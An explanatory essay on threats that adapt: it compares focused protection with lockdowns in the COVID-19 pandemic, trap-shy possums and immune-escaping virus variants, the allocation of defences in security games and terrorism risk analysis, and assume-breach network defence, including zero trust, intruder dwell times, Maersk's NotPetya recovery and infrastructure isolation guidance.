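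So a reasonable person could have preferred focused protection if they expected very tight shielding and doubted that a vaccine would come soon. Holding both views was hard to justify even then. The English and Scottish experience gave no reason to expect a 90% cut, and Kulldorff himself had said in September, in Jacobin's *We Need a Radically Different Approach to the Pandemic* (2020), that a vaccine might be as little as three months away. Suppressing the virus first also kept both options open, because a government could still switch to focused protection in the spring but could not reverse infections it had already allowed.

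Christensen (2026) reports in *NIH director temporarily steps in to run CDC* that vaccines became available two months after the declaration. An epidemic meant to last three to six months would still have been under way then.

### The harm done by lockdowns

Neither side tried to measure the harms of lockdowns and infection on a common scale. Gupta said that widespread starvation was another serious consequence of lockdowns. Reporting this, Lenzer cited an Oxfam warning that disrupted food supplies could kill 12,000 people a day, compared with about 10,000 a day who had died of COVID-19 in April. That compares a forecast with recorded deaths. An epidemic that made many workers ill at once would also have disrupted food supplies.

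Economists gave some support to treating age groups differently. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021) found that policies aimed at particular age or risk groups did much better than the best uniform policy, and that stricter protection of the most vulnerable group brought most of the gain. In MIT Sloan's example, a government willing to lose 10% of a year's GDP could more than halve the death rate by locking down older people more strictly than everyone else, saving 1.37 million American lives.

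This is evidence for focusing protection, but it supports a different policy from the declaration's. The model compares targeted restrictions with uniform ones, whereas the declaration would have lifted restrictions on everyone at low risk. Even when the economists added limits on contact between people over and under 65, the lockdown in the model lasted about a year.

### Sweden and Florida

Both sides cited particular places as evidence. Kulldorff told Lenzer that Sweden had kept schools open for children aged 1 to 15 without any COVID-19 deaths among them. He also said that the United States had overtaken Sweden in deaths per head, even though Sweden's population was older. Supporters of the declaration also cited Florida, which lifted most of its statewide restrictions in late September 2020.

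Age-adjusted excess deaths are the fairest measure for such comparisons. Excess deaths don't depend on how often a place tests for the virus, and they include people who died because a lockdown delayed their treatment, so they capture some of the harm from both the virus and lockdowns. Age adjustment shows what each place's death rate would be if they all had the same mix of ages.

Adjusting for age can change how states rank. Suppose that in two states the pandemic kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 20 of every 100,000 younger people. If 21% of the first state's population is over 65, it would have 226 deaths per 100,000 people. If 13% of the second state's population is over 65, it would have 147. The first state's death rate would be more than 50% higher, even though people of the same age faced the same risk in both. Florida has an unusually old population, so comparisons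 that don't adjust for age are unfair to it.

Even well-adjusted figures can support different conclusions. Sweden can look good compared with the United States but bad compared with Norway or Finland, which are more like it in climate, income and household size. A count that stops in December 2020 favours places that delayed infection, while one that runs for several years also reflects how many people accepted a vaccine. The expected number of deaths is also an estimate, and changing it slightly can reverse a close comparison.

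Neither Sweden nor Florida carried out focused protection. Smith and colleagues write that Sweden imposed few restrictions on the general population but banned visits to care homes, yet care home residents made up a high proportion of its COVID-19 deaths in the first wave. This is evidence against the most important part of the strategy. Sweden also had paid sick leave from the first day, which Baral thought the United States badly needed before it relaxed its rules. Florida reopened less than three months before vaccination began, so most of its record after reopening comes from a partly vaccinated population.

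Sweden avoided both strict stay-at-home orders and the uncontrolled epidemic that the Bath team simulated, because people cut their contacts voluntarily. This weakens the case for the harshest restrictions. It is also a problem for focused protection, because cautious people slow the build-up of immunity that the strategy depends on. Kulldorff's point about schools is strong evidence that the virus rarely killed children, but it cannot show how often pupils infected their teachers or grandparents.

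### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings partly support both sides. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) concluded that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments did and failed to do. According to the report's summary, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), the lockdowns also "left lasting scars on society and the economy", delayed diagnosis and treatment, and made inequality worse. The harms that the declaration listed were therefore largely real, but the Inquiry's remedy of acting earlier so that lockdowns are not needed was closer to the memorandum's.

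Critics disputed the evidence behind that conclusion. UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. In February 2026 the head of the UK's statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry about how the report had presented modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*.

Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the declaration, now runs the US health agencies he used to criticise. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2025 and acting head of the CDC in February 2026, a post he still held in late July, according to CBS News' *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"* (2026). In January 2026, he and other NIH leaders wrote that lockdowns, school closures and masking had "lacked robust confirmatory evidence", as The Spokesman-Review's *White House taps Jay Bhattacharya, CDC critic,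 to lead agency for now* reports. Focused protection, which no country had tried in the form he proposed, also lacked such evidence.

Matt Willis, who ran the pandemic response in Marin County, California, debated Bhattacharya in public in 2024, after five other people had declined the invitation. In *The test of open dialogue*, he writes that he still considers the proposal to have been ethically, epidemiologically and logistically difficult. But during the pandemic he held monthly meetings with researchers who questioned the restrictions, and he credits them with helping his county balance the physical, mental and social harms. Health officials elsewhere were less open. Willis notes that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote privately in 2020 that the declaration needed a "swift and devastating" published rebuttal.

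Bhattacharya's appointments make it more likely that an American government would try focused protection in another pandemic, though they have no bearing on whether it would have worked in 2020. The practical measures its authors listed would need to be in place before the virus arrived.

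## Threats that do not choose and threats that adapt

The coronavirus infected whoever it reached, whether or not a care home had weak defences. None of the other threats in the earlier cases chose its targets either. Managers could therefore estimate how often a threat would arrive and assume that their own defences wouldn't change where it went next. That assumption is dangerous when a threat can adapt.

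Passive threats arrive by chance. A tree falls on a fence, or a rat boards a boat that happens to be going to an island. Past rates of such events are a fair guide to future ones.

Evolving threats change because of the defences they meet, but without foresight. Traps kill bold animals and leave shy ones, and an animal that has had a bad experience with one trap may avoid the next. A virus variant that can infect immune people replaces one that can't.

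Adaptive adversaries, such as terrorists, burglars and intruders in computer networks, observe a defence and change their target or method in response. They can wait and find a weak point before they attack.

### Predators that avoid traps

Some of the best measurements of an evolving threat come from a 120-hectare forest reserve in New Zealand. For *Invasive mammal control selects for trap-recalcitrant behaviour and personality*, Johnstone, Garvey and Hickling (2024) set 109 kill traps there and removed more than 95% of the possums in 20 weeks. Catching each possum took 12 trap nights (a trap night is one trap set for one night) at the start and 560 by the end.

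Most of that increase came from the fall in possum numbers. With a twentieth of the possums left, each catch would have taken about 240 trap nights even if the survivors had been as easy to catch as the rest. Shyness probably explains the remaining factor of 2.3. Camera footage supports this, because the chance that a possum died when it met a trap fell by 59%, which would multiply the effort by 2.4. In behavioural tests, possums caught alive at the end were also shyer than those caught before trapping began.

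Falling catches can therefore make a campaign look more successful than it is. In *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control*, Vattiato, Garvey and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to the catches from this reserve and concluded that the reserve had probably held a small group of very trappable possums and a larger group of shy ones. If, for example, 30 possums each had a 50% chance of being caught in any week and another 70 each had a 5% chance, the catch in the tenth week would be 88% lower than in the first, but 42 of the 100 possums would still be alive at the end of that week.

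Twenty weeks is too short for possums to have evolved. The traps removed the bold ones, and shy parents don't always have shy young. Over longer periods, inherited change is a real possibility. Murphy, Sjoberg and colleagues (2022), in *Body Odours as Lures for Stoats Mustela erminea*, warn that years of trapping in one place may select for stoats that no trap will catch. Poison can also select for animals that tolerate it. *De Novo Transcriptome Assembly and Annotation of Liver and Brain Tissues* cites reports of tolerance to 1080, a poison widely used against possums, in Australian rabbits and possums and in laboratory rats. It did not test whether New Zealand's possums are becoming tolerant.

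Managers can still stay ahead, because a possum cannot anticipate a change of method. *Too cautious to catch* (Hess, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers caught one possum in nine days. They then laid a trail of Oreo biscuits into the trap and caught 15 in 20 days. Cameras showed one survivor eating the biscuits around the trap, but it wouldn't put its head inside. The researchers added a more open trap and caught it two nights later.

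### Variants that escaped immunity

Viruses change much faster than possums. According to *Impact of First SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection Variant on Serological Responses Against Omicron*, scientists considered reinfection relatively rare until the Omicron variants emerged in November 2021. Omicron then spread rapidly even though most people had been vaccinated, infected or both, and the first vaccines worked less well against it. *Predictive modeling of immune escape and antigenic grouping of SARS-CoV-2 variants* lists seven new strains that have replaced the dominant one worldwide since 2020, most recently BA.3.2.

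A modest advantage is enough to cause such a replacement. Suppose one infection in 1,000 involves a new variant, and each of those leads to 1.5 times as many further infections as one with the old strain. The ratio of new to old grows by half with each round of infection, so the two become equally common after about 17 rounds. At five days per round, that takes about 12 weeks.

The virus mutates at random, and widespread immunity favours the mutations that get past it. Long infections in people with weakened immune systems have probably produced some of the most altered variants. Shielding was meant to protect many of these people, so preventing their infections might also have slowed the virus's evolution.

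Escape from immunity is often only partial. In *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 immune escape using antigenic cartography*, te Marvelde, Mykytyn and colleagues (2026) vaccinated hamsters against the JN.1 variant and then infected them with JN.1 or one of two related variants. The vaccine blocked all three variants in the lower airways, but one still multiplied in the upper airways.

### Dividing one unit of defence among three sites

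Resources should be divided differently when an adversary can see the defences. Suppose three sites are worth 100, 60 and 40, and a manager has one unit of defence to divide among them. Assigning a share x to a site cuts the chance of losing it in an attack from 1 to 1 − x.

| Plan | Shares | Average loss if a site is struck at random | Loss if an adversary picks the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first site | 1, 0, 0 | 33.3 | 60 |
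| In proportion to value | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 41.3 | 50 |
| Equal loss at every site | 0.61, 0.35, 0.03 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

Against a random threat, defending the most valuable site saves the most, so the manager should spend everything there. The average loss is then (0 + 60 + 40) ÷ 3, or 33.3. An adversary that sees this plan will attack the second site and destroy 60.

To limit what an adversary can do, the manager has to reduce the worst possible loss. That means moving defence towards whichever site would lose the most, until all three would lose the same amount, L:

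**100(1 − a) = 60(1 − b) = 40(1 − c) = L, with a + b + c = 1**

Each site's share is 1 − L/v, where v is the site's value. The shares sum to 1, so 3 − L(1/100 + 1/60 + 1/40) = 1, which gives an L of 38.7 and the shares in the last row. Dividing the budget in proportion to value does worse than this plan against both kinds of threat, even though it seems fair.

Equalising the losses results in a loss that is 5.4 higher if the threat is random and 21.3 lower if it is an adversary. A manager choosing between the first and last plans should equalise if the chance of facing an adversary is above about 20%.

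### Security games

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the general solution for cases where each extra unit of defence at a site has the same effect as the last. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where defence has the greatest impact, whereas the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

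In this kind of contest, which economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees the commitment and responds. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also considered spending on borders and intelligence, which can protect every site at once. In the three-site example, spending the whole unit on a border would have to stop at least 61% of attacks to do as well as dividing the unit among sites, because any attacker who got through would take the site worth 100.

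Some defences, such as a single guard, cannot be divided among the three sites. In a Stackelberg security game, the manager instead chooses the guard's post at random each day. If the guard fully protects the chosen site and the probabilities of choosing each site are 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03, the expected loss is again 38.7 wherever the adversary strikes. This holds even if the adversary knows the probabilities, but not if it knows where the guard is that day. If someone leaks the roster every morning, the average loss rises to about 75, which is worse than leaving the guard permanently at the first site. The US Federal Air Marshals Service has used software based on these games to assign armed marshals to flights.

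Other models include what the defender can do after an attack. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* describes one in which the defender invests in measures such as emergency vaccines, the attacker sees those investments and strikes, and the defender then limits the damage.

The equal-loss plan does not require the manager to know what the adversary wants, but such knowledge is still valuable. A manager who learned that the adversary could not reach the first site could hold the loss to 24 by spending 0.6 on the second and 0.4 on the third. Without that information, the manager would need another three-quarters of a unit of defence to do as well.

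### When past attacks mislead

Many risk analysts estimate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this formula, which the US Department of Homeland Security used, can send money to the wrong place. They invented a record of attacks by two methods:

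| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always used it, so a defender who sees only the totals will think A is about four times as likely to succeed as B. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rate with B stays the same.

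Real attackers do switch. As governments protected official and military buildings better, terrorists turned to other targets.

Attackers can also gather information before they act. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack on one port has a 30% chance of success and an attack on a second has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Under the formula, all the defences should go to the second port, where they would cut deaths from an otherwise successful attack by 900,000. Splitting the defences would cut them by 800,000 at either port. If the attackers can discover in advance whether the second attack would work, they will choose the first port in the 40% of cases where it would not. Splitting the defences then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only the second port.

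A risk ranking can become inaccurate if attackers obtain it. They may avoid the top targets because the defender is ready there, avoid the bottom ones because they look too difficult, and choose one from the middle, where the defender was not expecting an attack.

### The case for keeping probabilities

Brown and Cox were responding to an article by Ezell and colleagues, who called expected damage a useful first measure of terrorism risk. Ezell's group argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for terrorists and earthquakes alike. Ezell and Collins then defended this position in a letter. Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer that letter in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*.

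The letter said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they assess the chance of an attack. It also objected that Brown and Cox had offered only toy examples, with no proof that their methods would work for a whole country. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers know, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

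Brown and Cox are right on both points, but a counterexample shows that the formula can fail, not how often it does. Neither article tests their approach against real attacks, though they say that better analysis is easy. They too need probabilities, since the port example starts with chances of 30% and 60%.

The dispute is easier to settle if defenders separate two kinds of probability. Engineers can test how often a lock or a fence fails, and that rate is useful against any opponent. Estimates of the chance that an adversary will choose a particular target are much less reliable, because that chance changes when the defences do. But defenders who ignored likelihood altogether would spend heavily on attacks that nobody can carry out.

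### What changes for a refuge

Secrecy and deception are much more valuable against an adversary than against rats, which can't use a published map of the rangers' traps. Suppose the manager in the three-site example builds a convincing copy of the most valuable site, with defences that look the same and cost nothing. An attacker who can't tell the two apart will strike the real one half the time, and the expected loss under the best plan falls from 38.7 to 32.4.

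Defenders sometimes do better by revealing information. Brown and Cox point out that attackers may give up if they learn that an attack would fail. In their port example, attackers who could research both options would find 28% of the time that neither would work. A defender should hide rosters and weak points but may gain from letting attackers see that the defences are strong.

Identical defences can also fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure. Spreading Tasmanian devils across many sites works because fires at different sites are largely independent. If five refuges each have an independent 10% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. But if all five share one design, and an adversary has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that defeats them all, that chance rises to 10%.

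Using a second, unrelated design at two of the refuges cuts the chance of losing every refuge from 10% to 1%, while adding a sixth refuge with the old design doesn't reduce it. But two designs also give the adversary two chances to find a flaw, so the chance of losing at least one refuge rises from 10% to 19%. Variety therefore makes most sense when the refuges hold copies of the same asset, such as populations of one species, and is harder to justify when each refuge holds something irreplaceable.

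Evolving threats can cause common-mode failure too. Researchers filmed 28 wild-caught stoats with three types of disabled trap, according to Landcare Research. Scimex's *Shy stoats avoid tripping traps* reports that a box trap would have caught three in four stoats the first time they encountered it, but no design worked for every temperament. Using the same trap across a whole region would tend to leave the same kind of stoat alive everywhere. Similarly, a Tasmanian devil's resistance to one of the species' two transmissible tumours may not protect it against the other.

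A quiet period is much weaker evidence of security when the threat is an adversary. At Maungatautari, an animal would probably find and use a hole in the fence within a day, so a week without intruders suggested that the fence was sound. An adversary might find the hole and wait. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. An attacker who strikes without waiting for a good chance succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance above 99% will wait 100 days on average and then almost certainly succeed. Those 100 quiet days would look like good security. Staging a mock attack, as researchers did when they released a single rat on an island, is a much better test.

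People inside the refuge can also let the threat in. Infected carers unintentionally brought the coronavirus into care homes, but tests could identify them. An adversary can bribe, threaten or deceive someone, which a medical test can't detect. If 60 staff can open the gate and each has a 1 in 200 chance of giving in, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. Letting only ten people open the gate cuts this to 5%. Requiring two of the 60 to open it together cuts it to 4% or less, as long as one person's decision doesn't influence another's.

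### What stays the same

Adversaries also have limited resources. They can't attack every site at once, and studying one refuge leaves them less time for others. Defenders still have to choose what to protect.

Physical barriers also keep much of their value. A mouse too big for a 6 mm gap won't get through however long it tries. People can bring ladders and cutting tools, but they still have to reach the fence, and cutting it takes time and makes noise. The delay can be enough if guards arrive before the intruders get in.

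Every attempt also carries some risk for the attacker, and defenders can increase that risk. An attacker with a 1% chance of success who can try 100 times without penalty has a 63% chance of getting in, and one who can keep trying forever will eventually succeed. If guards catch the attacker after one failed attempt in ten, and capture ends the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. Detecting failed attempts is therefore valuable even when most go unnoticed, provided the adversary can't easily replace whoever is caught.

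## Computer networks run as if an intruder were already inside

People who break into computer networks can usually try again after a failure. Many work from countries where the police won't pursue them, and a single success may be enough. Security officials have therefore largely stopped expecting to keep every intruder out. They design networks as if one were already inside, a doctrine called assume breach. They still guard the boundary, but they also limit what an intruder can reach, keep looking for intruders, and prepare to rebuild whatever is destroyed.

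### Why the perimeter failed

For years, most organisations relied on a perimeter, using a firewall to filter traffic between the internal network and the internet. Anyone inside the perimeter could reach most of the organisation's systems. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010), an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recalled an industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. Kindervag argued that criminals could now get through the shell and would find everything inside open to them.

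One of his examples was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus. Cummings had access to clients' passwords and sold them to a criminal group, which stole about 30,000 identities. He left the job in 2000, but the thefts went on until 2002, when one of the bureaus' customers noticed them. The thieves were using valid passwords, so a better firewall would not have helped.

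Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. A group called the Jericho Forum was criticising reliance on perimeters in 2004, and Microsoft dates its own assume-breach strategy to 2009. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who led the protection of secret government networks at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference that designers had to assume adversaries would get in. Fox News reported that Mike McConnell, a former head of the agency, said an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every one of any consequence.

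*Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* (Rash, 2010) pointed out that Plunkett's advice was hardly new, since good designers had always planned for breaches. But it mattered that the NSA was now saying this in public about the networks it guarded.

Google went furthest in applying this idea. Thinkst's *Farseeing* (2017) traces the company's change of approach to a 2009 intrusion known as Aurora, in which attackers who had crossed the perimeter could reach internal systems. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives more everyday reasons. Employees were working from home and on phones, contractors in the office needed only a few systems, and people regularly carried infected laptops inside the perimeter. By 2011 Google had decided that being on the office network should no longer give access to anything.

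Perimeters have not become much easier to defend since then. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, found that intruders most often got in through software flaws (32% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025), followed by deceptive phone calls (11%). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the manufacturer released a fix. Even an organisation that installs every fix at once would therefore be exposed for a time.

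### Checking every request

Kindervag called his alternative zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US standards institute NIST, sets out the usual version. Its central rule is that a request from inside the network deserves no more trust than one from outside.

Suppose an accountant wants to open a payroll file. A gateway in front of the file holds the request and passes it to a program called the policy engine. The engine checks who is asking, whether the laptop belongs to the company and has current software, and whether the time and place are normal for that person. If the results are good enough, the gateway opens a connection to that file for that session. This doesn't give the accountant access to anything else, and the gateway can close the connection if something changes.

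NIST compares the older approach to an airport where staff check passengers once and then let them wander around the departure area. Zero trust moves the check as close as possible to each gate, so each system gets its own small boundary.

The checks depend on accurate records. Tishbi and colleagues warn that inaccurate data about staff and devices can lock out honest employees or let in intruders, and Google worked hard to clean up its data before changing anything important. The system that decides who gets access also becomes a target. Mandiant has seen intruders take over the software that manages identities and create their own administrator accounts, which the gateways will then let through.

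### Least privilege and segmentation

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. It limits what an intruder can reach with a stolen password and removes temptation for employees. In 2008, US State Department employees looked up the passport records of presidential candidates, and one said he did it out of idle curiosity. They could do this only because their accounts gave them access to files they didn't need to see.

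Limiting people to the access they need works less well against those who misuse that access. Kindervag describes an employee in Atlanta who put more than a dozen former colleagues back on the payroll and collected about $300,000 of their wages over three years. Somebody has to be able to add people to a payroll, but a company can reduce the risk by having a different person approve the payments.

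Segmentation divides the network into parts with guarded gateways between them, much like the inner fences at Maungatautari. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers in one open network, and an intruder who takes over any of them can reach the rest. If the company divides them into 20 segments of 50, and each gateway stops 90% of attempts to cross it, an intruder who tries every gateway once will reach 145 computers on average. If the intruder starts in a random segment, the chance of reaching the one that controls the factory is 14.5%.

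An intruder who can keep trying will do better than that, so somebody has to watch the gateways for failed attempts.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Monitoring inside the network looks for behaviour that doesn't fit, such as an accountant's laptop trying to connect to a pump controller. Security firms measure its success by dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and the first detection. Mandiant's figures for 2025 vary greatly with the intruder's aim:

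| Intrusions investigated | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | 122 days (median) |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a hidden means of access | 393 days (average) |

The overall median has risen slightly from 11 days in 2024, but it was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, which republishes security news. Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall since 2015. Organisations found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% a year earlier.

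A change in crime may also explain part of the fall. Gangs that use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, have to announce themselves to get their money. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. If a gang sends its demand after five days, the dwell time is short even though the victim detected nothing. The figures also leave out intruders not yet found.

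Long intrusions are hard to investigate because many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the records of the first 303 are gone, including any that showed how the intruder got in. Mandiant therefore advises organisations to keep records longer, and to copy them immediately to a separate place because intruders delete them.

Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to a second group. The median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it enters. Staff can't respond to an alarm in 22 seconds, so they have to treat even minor alarms as the possible start of a serious attack.

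The best-known long intrusion is by Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. In February 2024 American agencies warned that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Because many of the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future conflict. It mostly used real accounts and the networks' own tools, so it left few unusual traces.

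American officials could remove Volt Typhoon from the places where they found it, but they could not show that they had found every place. Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Congress in January 2024 that the known cases were probably the tip of the iceberg. An NSA official said in 2025 that the group had failed to stay hidden. That may be true of the intrusions that were discovered, but there may be others that were not. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports that in 2026 CISA was still warning of adversaries embedded in critical systems, without tying the warning to a particular group.

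### Backups that an intruder cannot reach

If an intruder succeeds, the organisation has to rebuild its systems from backups. Ransomware gangs know this, and according to Kutscher they now deliberately destroy backups along with the systems that manage user accounts. A backup that is connected to the main network and open to the same administrators is likely to be lost with everything else.

In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which systems. Each kept a copy of the others' data, which protected the company if one or two failed, so it had no separate backup. NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once.

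One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, and none of the local staff had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague who carried it to England. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

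A planned offline copy would have given the same protection as the power cut. Mandiant recommends keeping copies that nobody can alter and setting up a separate place where staff can clean and test systems before reconnecting them. Otherwise, an organisation may restore the intruder along with its data, especially if the intruder arrived months before the backup.

Organisations also need to practise. Microsoft employs a full-time red team that attacks the company's own systems using the methods of real intruders. The blue team gets no warning and has to detect the attack, work out how far it has gone and remove it. The single-rat release experiment tested island defences in a similar way. An exercise can show that a backup is unreadable, or that only one employee knows how to restore it, while there is still time to fix the problem.

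### Removing the digital route to the worst outcome

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, the method that comes closest to asset-based protection. Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman, who worked on it there, describe it in their book *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021). In 2007, the laboratory's researchers had shown why such a method might be needed by wrecking a large diesel generator with commands sent to the equipment that connected it to the grid.

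The method starts from the assumption that a skilled and patient adversary will get in. It has four stages:

1. Managers and engineers choose the few events that the organisation could not tolerate, scoring each by such things as its duration, cost and danger to life.
2. They map everything the threatened function depends on, including suppliers, maintenance contractors and manuals.
3. They take the adversary's point of view and work out what an intruder would need to know and control to cause the event.
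4. They change the equipment or the way people run it so that the event can't happen by that route, or so that staff can stop it in time.

A water company might have three large pumps that supply a city. A stoppage of a few hours would be a nuisance, since the city has water in storage tanks. Destroying all three pumps would be intolerable, because they might take nine months to replace. Running without water can ruin a pump, and software normally prevents this. An intruder who controlled that software might remove the protection and hide the problem from the operators.

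Engineers can fit a float switch that cuts the power to the pump motor when the water gets too low. An intruder might get past better monitoring software, but no computer command can override the switch, because it is wired directly into the motor's circuit. An intruder could still stop the pumps, but a worker could restart them by hand the same day.

Suppose losing the pumps would cost $40 million, a one-day stoppage would cost $200,000, and the switches cost $3,000 a year including maintenance. The switches are worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack is above about 1 in 13,000. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, especially when the attacker adapts, but the company only needs to judge whether it is above that threshold.

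The same reasoning applies to a large transformer, which may take more than a year to replace. If the worst event is damage from overheating, engineers can fit a temperature switch that disconnects the transformer without using any software. The city might lose power for several hours, which is far better than losing the transformer. But a faulty switch could cause a blackout when nobody is attacking, so staff have to test it regularly.

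The method takes weeks of work by people who know the plant well, so an organisation can apply it to only a few functions. The finished analysis is also a guide to sabotage, so it has to be kept secret. The method suits machinery better than information. A float switch cannot protect a bank's records or a hospital's prescription list, which need offline copies and a way to work on paper.

### Operating while cut off

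Manual controls helped three regional electricity companies in Ukraine restore power within about six hours after a cyberattack on 23 December 2015. Intruders who had been in the companies' networks for months cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled computers and the equipment that carried commands to substations, so operators could not switch the power back on from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some breakers manually.

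Manual restoration worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. A more automated grid, with fewer staff and more distant substations, might take much longer to recover. Governments have since begun asking operators to prepare for this.

In its *CI Fortify* guidance (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, said companies that run critical infrastructure should be able to disconnect vital operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) from all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. They need both abilities because disconnection stops an intruder from sending new commands but doesn't remove harmful software already inside.

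CISA launched its own version in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the scenario operators should plan for, in which they can't trust telephone companies, internet connections or suppliers, and intruders already have a foothold in the control network. The American guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident.

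In July the agencies and their partners in Britain, Canada and New Zealand followed with technical advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). It begins as asset protection does. Operators first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, the customers who matter most, such as hospitals or military bases, and how much power or water those customers need. They then map the connections and decide where to cut them.

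For an imaginary electricity transmission company, the guidance suggests cutting connections in this order:

1. access for people working remotely;
2. remote access from within the company's own buildings;
3. all links between the control network and other company networks;
4. less important links with other companies' control networks;
5. everything else.

The early steps cost little, so a company can afford to take them on weak evidence. Suppose that ending remote work costs $5,000 a day and would prevent 30% of attacks, each costing $50 million. That step is worth taking whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.03% a day. If complete isolation costs $200,000 a day and would prevent 80% of attacks, the chance has to be above 0.5% a day to justify it. A risk that high would mean a 36% chance of an attack within three months, so complete isolation makes sense only in a serious crisis.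 Operators should settle these thresholds before they are under pressure.

Isolation is easy to get wrong. A control network may depend on the office network for something as minor as the correct time or a list of passwords, and engineers may discover this only when they disconnect the two. The agencies want operators to test all vital systems together, since testing one at a time can miss such links. They also recommend keeping a printed copy of the plan. Fuel, chemicals and outside engineers may be scarce because every other operator will need them at the same time.

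A network that stays cut off becomes weaker in some ways. Its software falls out of date, and outside experts can no longer help monitor it. Staff have to move data in and out on memory sticks, which can carry infections. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, probably entered a disconnected plant this way. A data diode, which lets information through in only one direction, can reduce the need for memory sticks, but installing one properly takes expertise.

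Some organisations cannot disconnect completely. A pipeline company, for example, may depend on a telephone company's cables to reach its distant valves. Under the guidance, such operators should treat those cables as hostile, use separate equipment to encrypt everything sent through them, and prepare to rebuild quickly.

### Evidence, cost and practice

It is hard to measure how much assume breach reduces losses. IBM's annual study of data breaches found in 2021 that a breach cost organisations with mature zero-trust systems an average of $3.28 million, compared with $5.04 million for those with none. IBM sells security services, and organisations that can afford mature systems probably also have better staff and newer equipment. The study covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it can't show how many breaches the systems prevented.

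The evidence is better for some individual measures. Maersk's recovery depended on an offline copy, and the Ukrainian companies restored power with manual controls. In both cases it is fairly clear what would have happened without these measures. But two cases can't show how often such measures will work, and none of the companies was following the doctrine as a whole.

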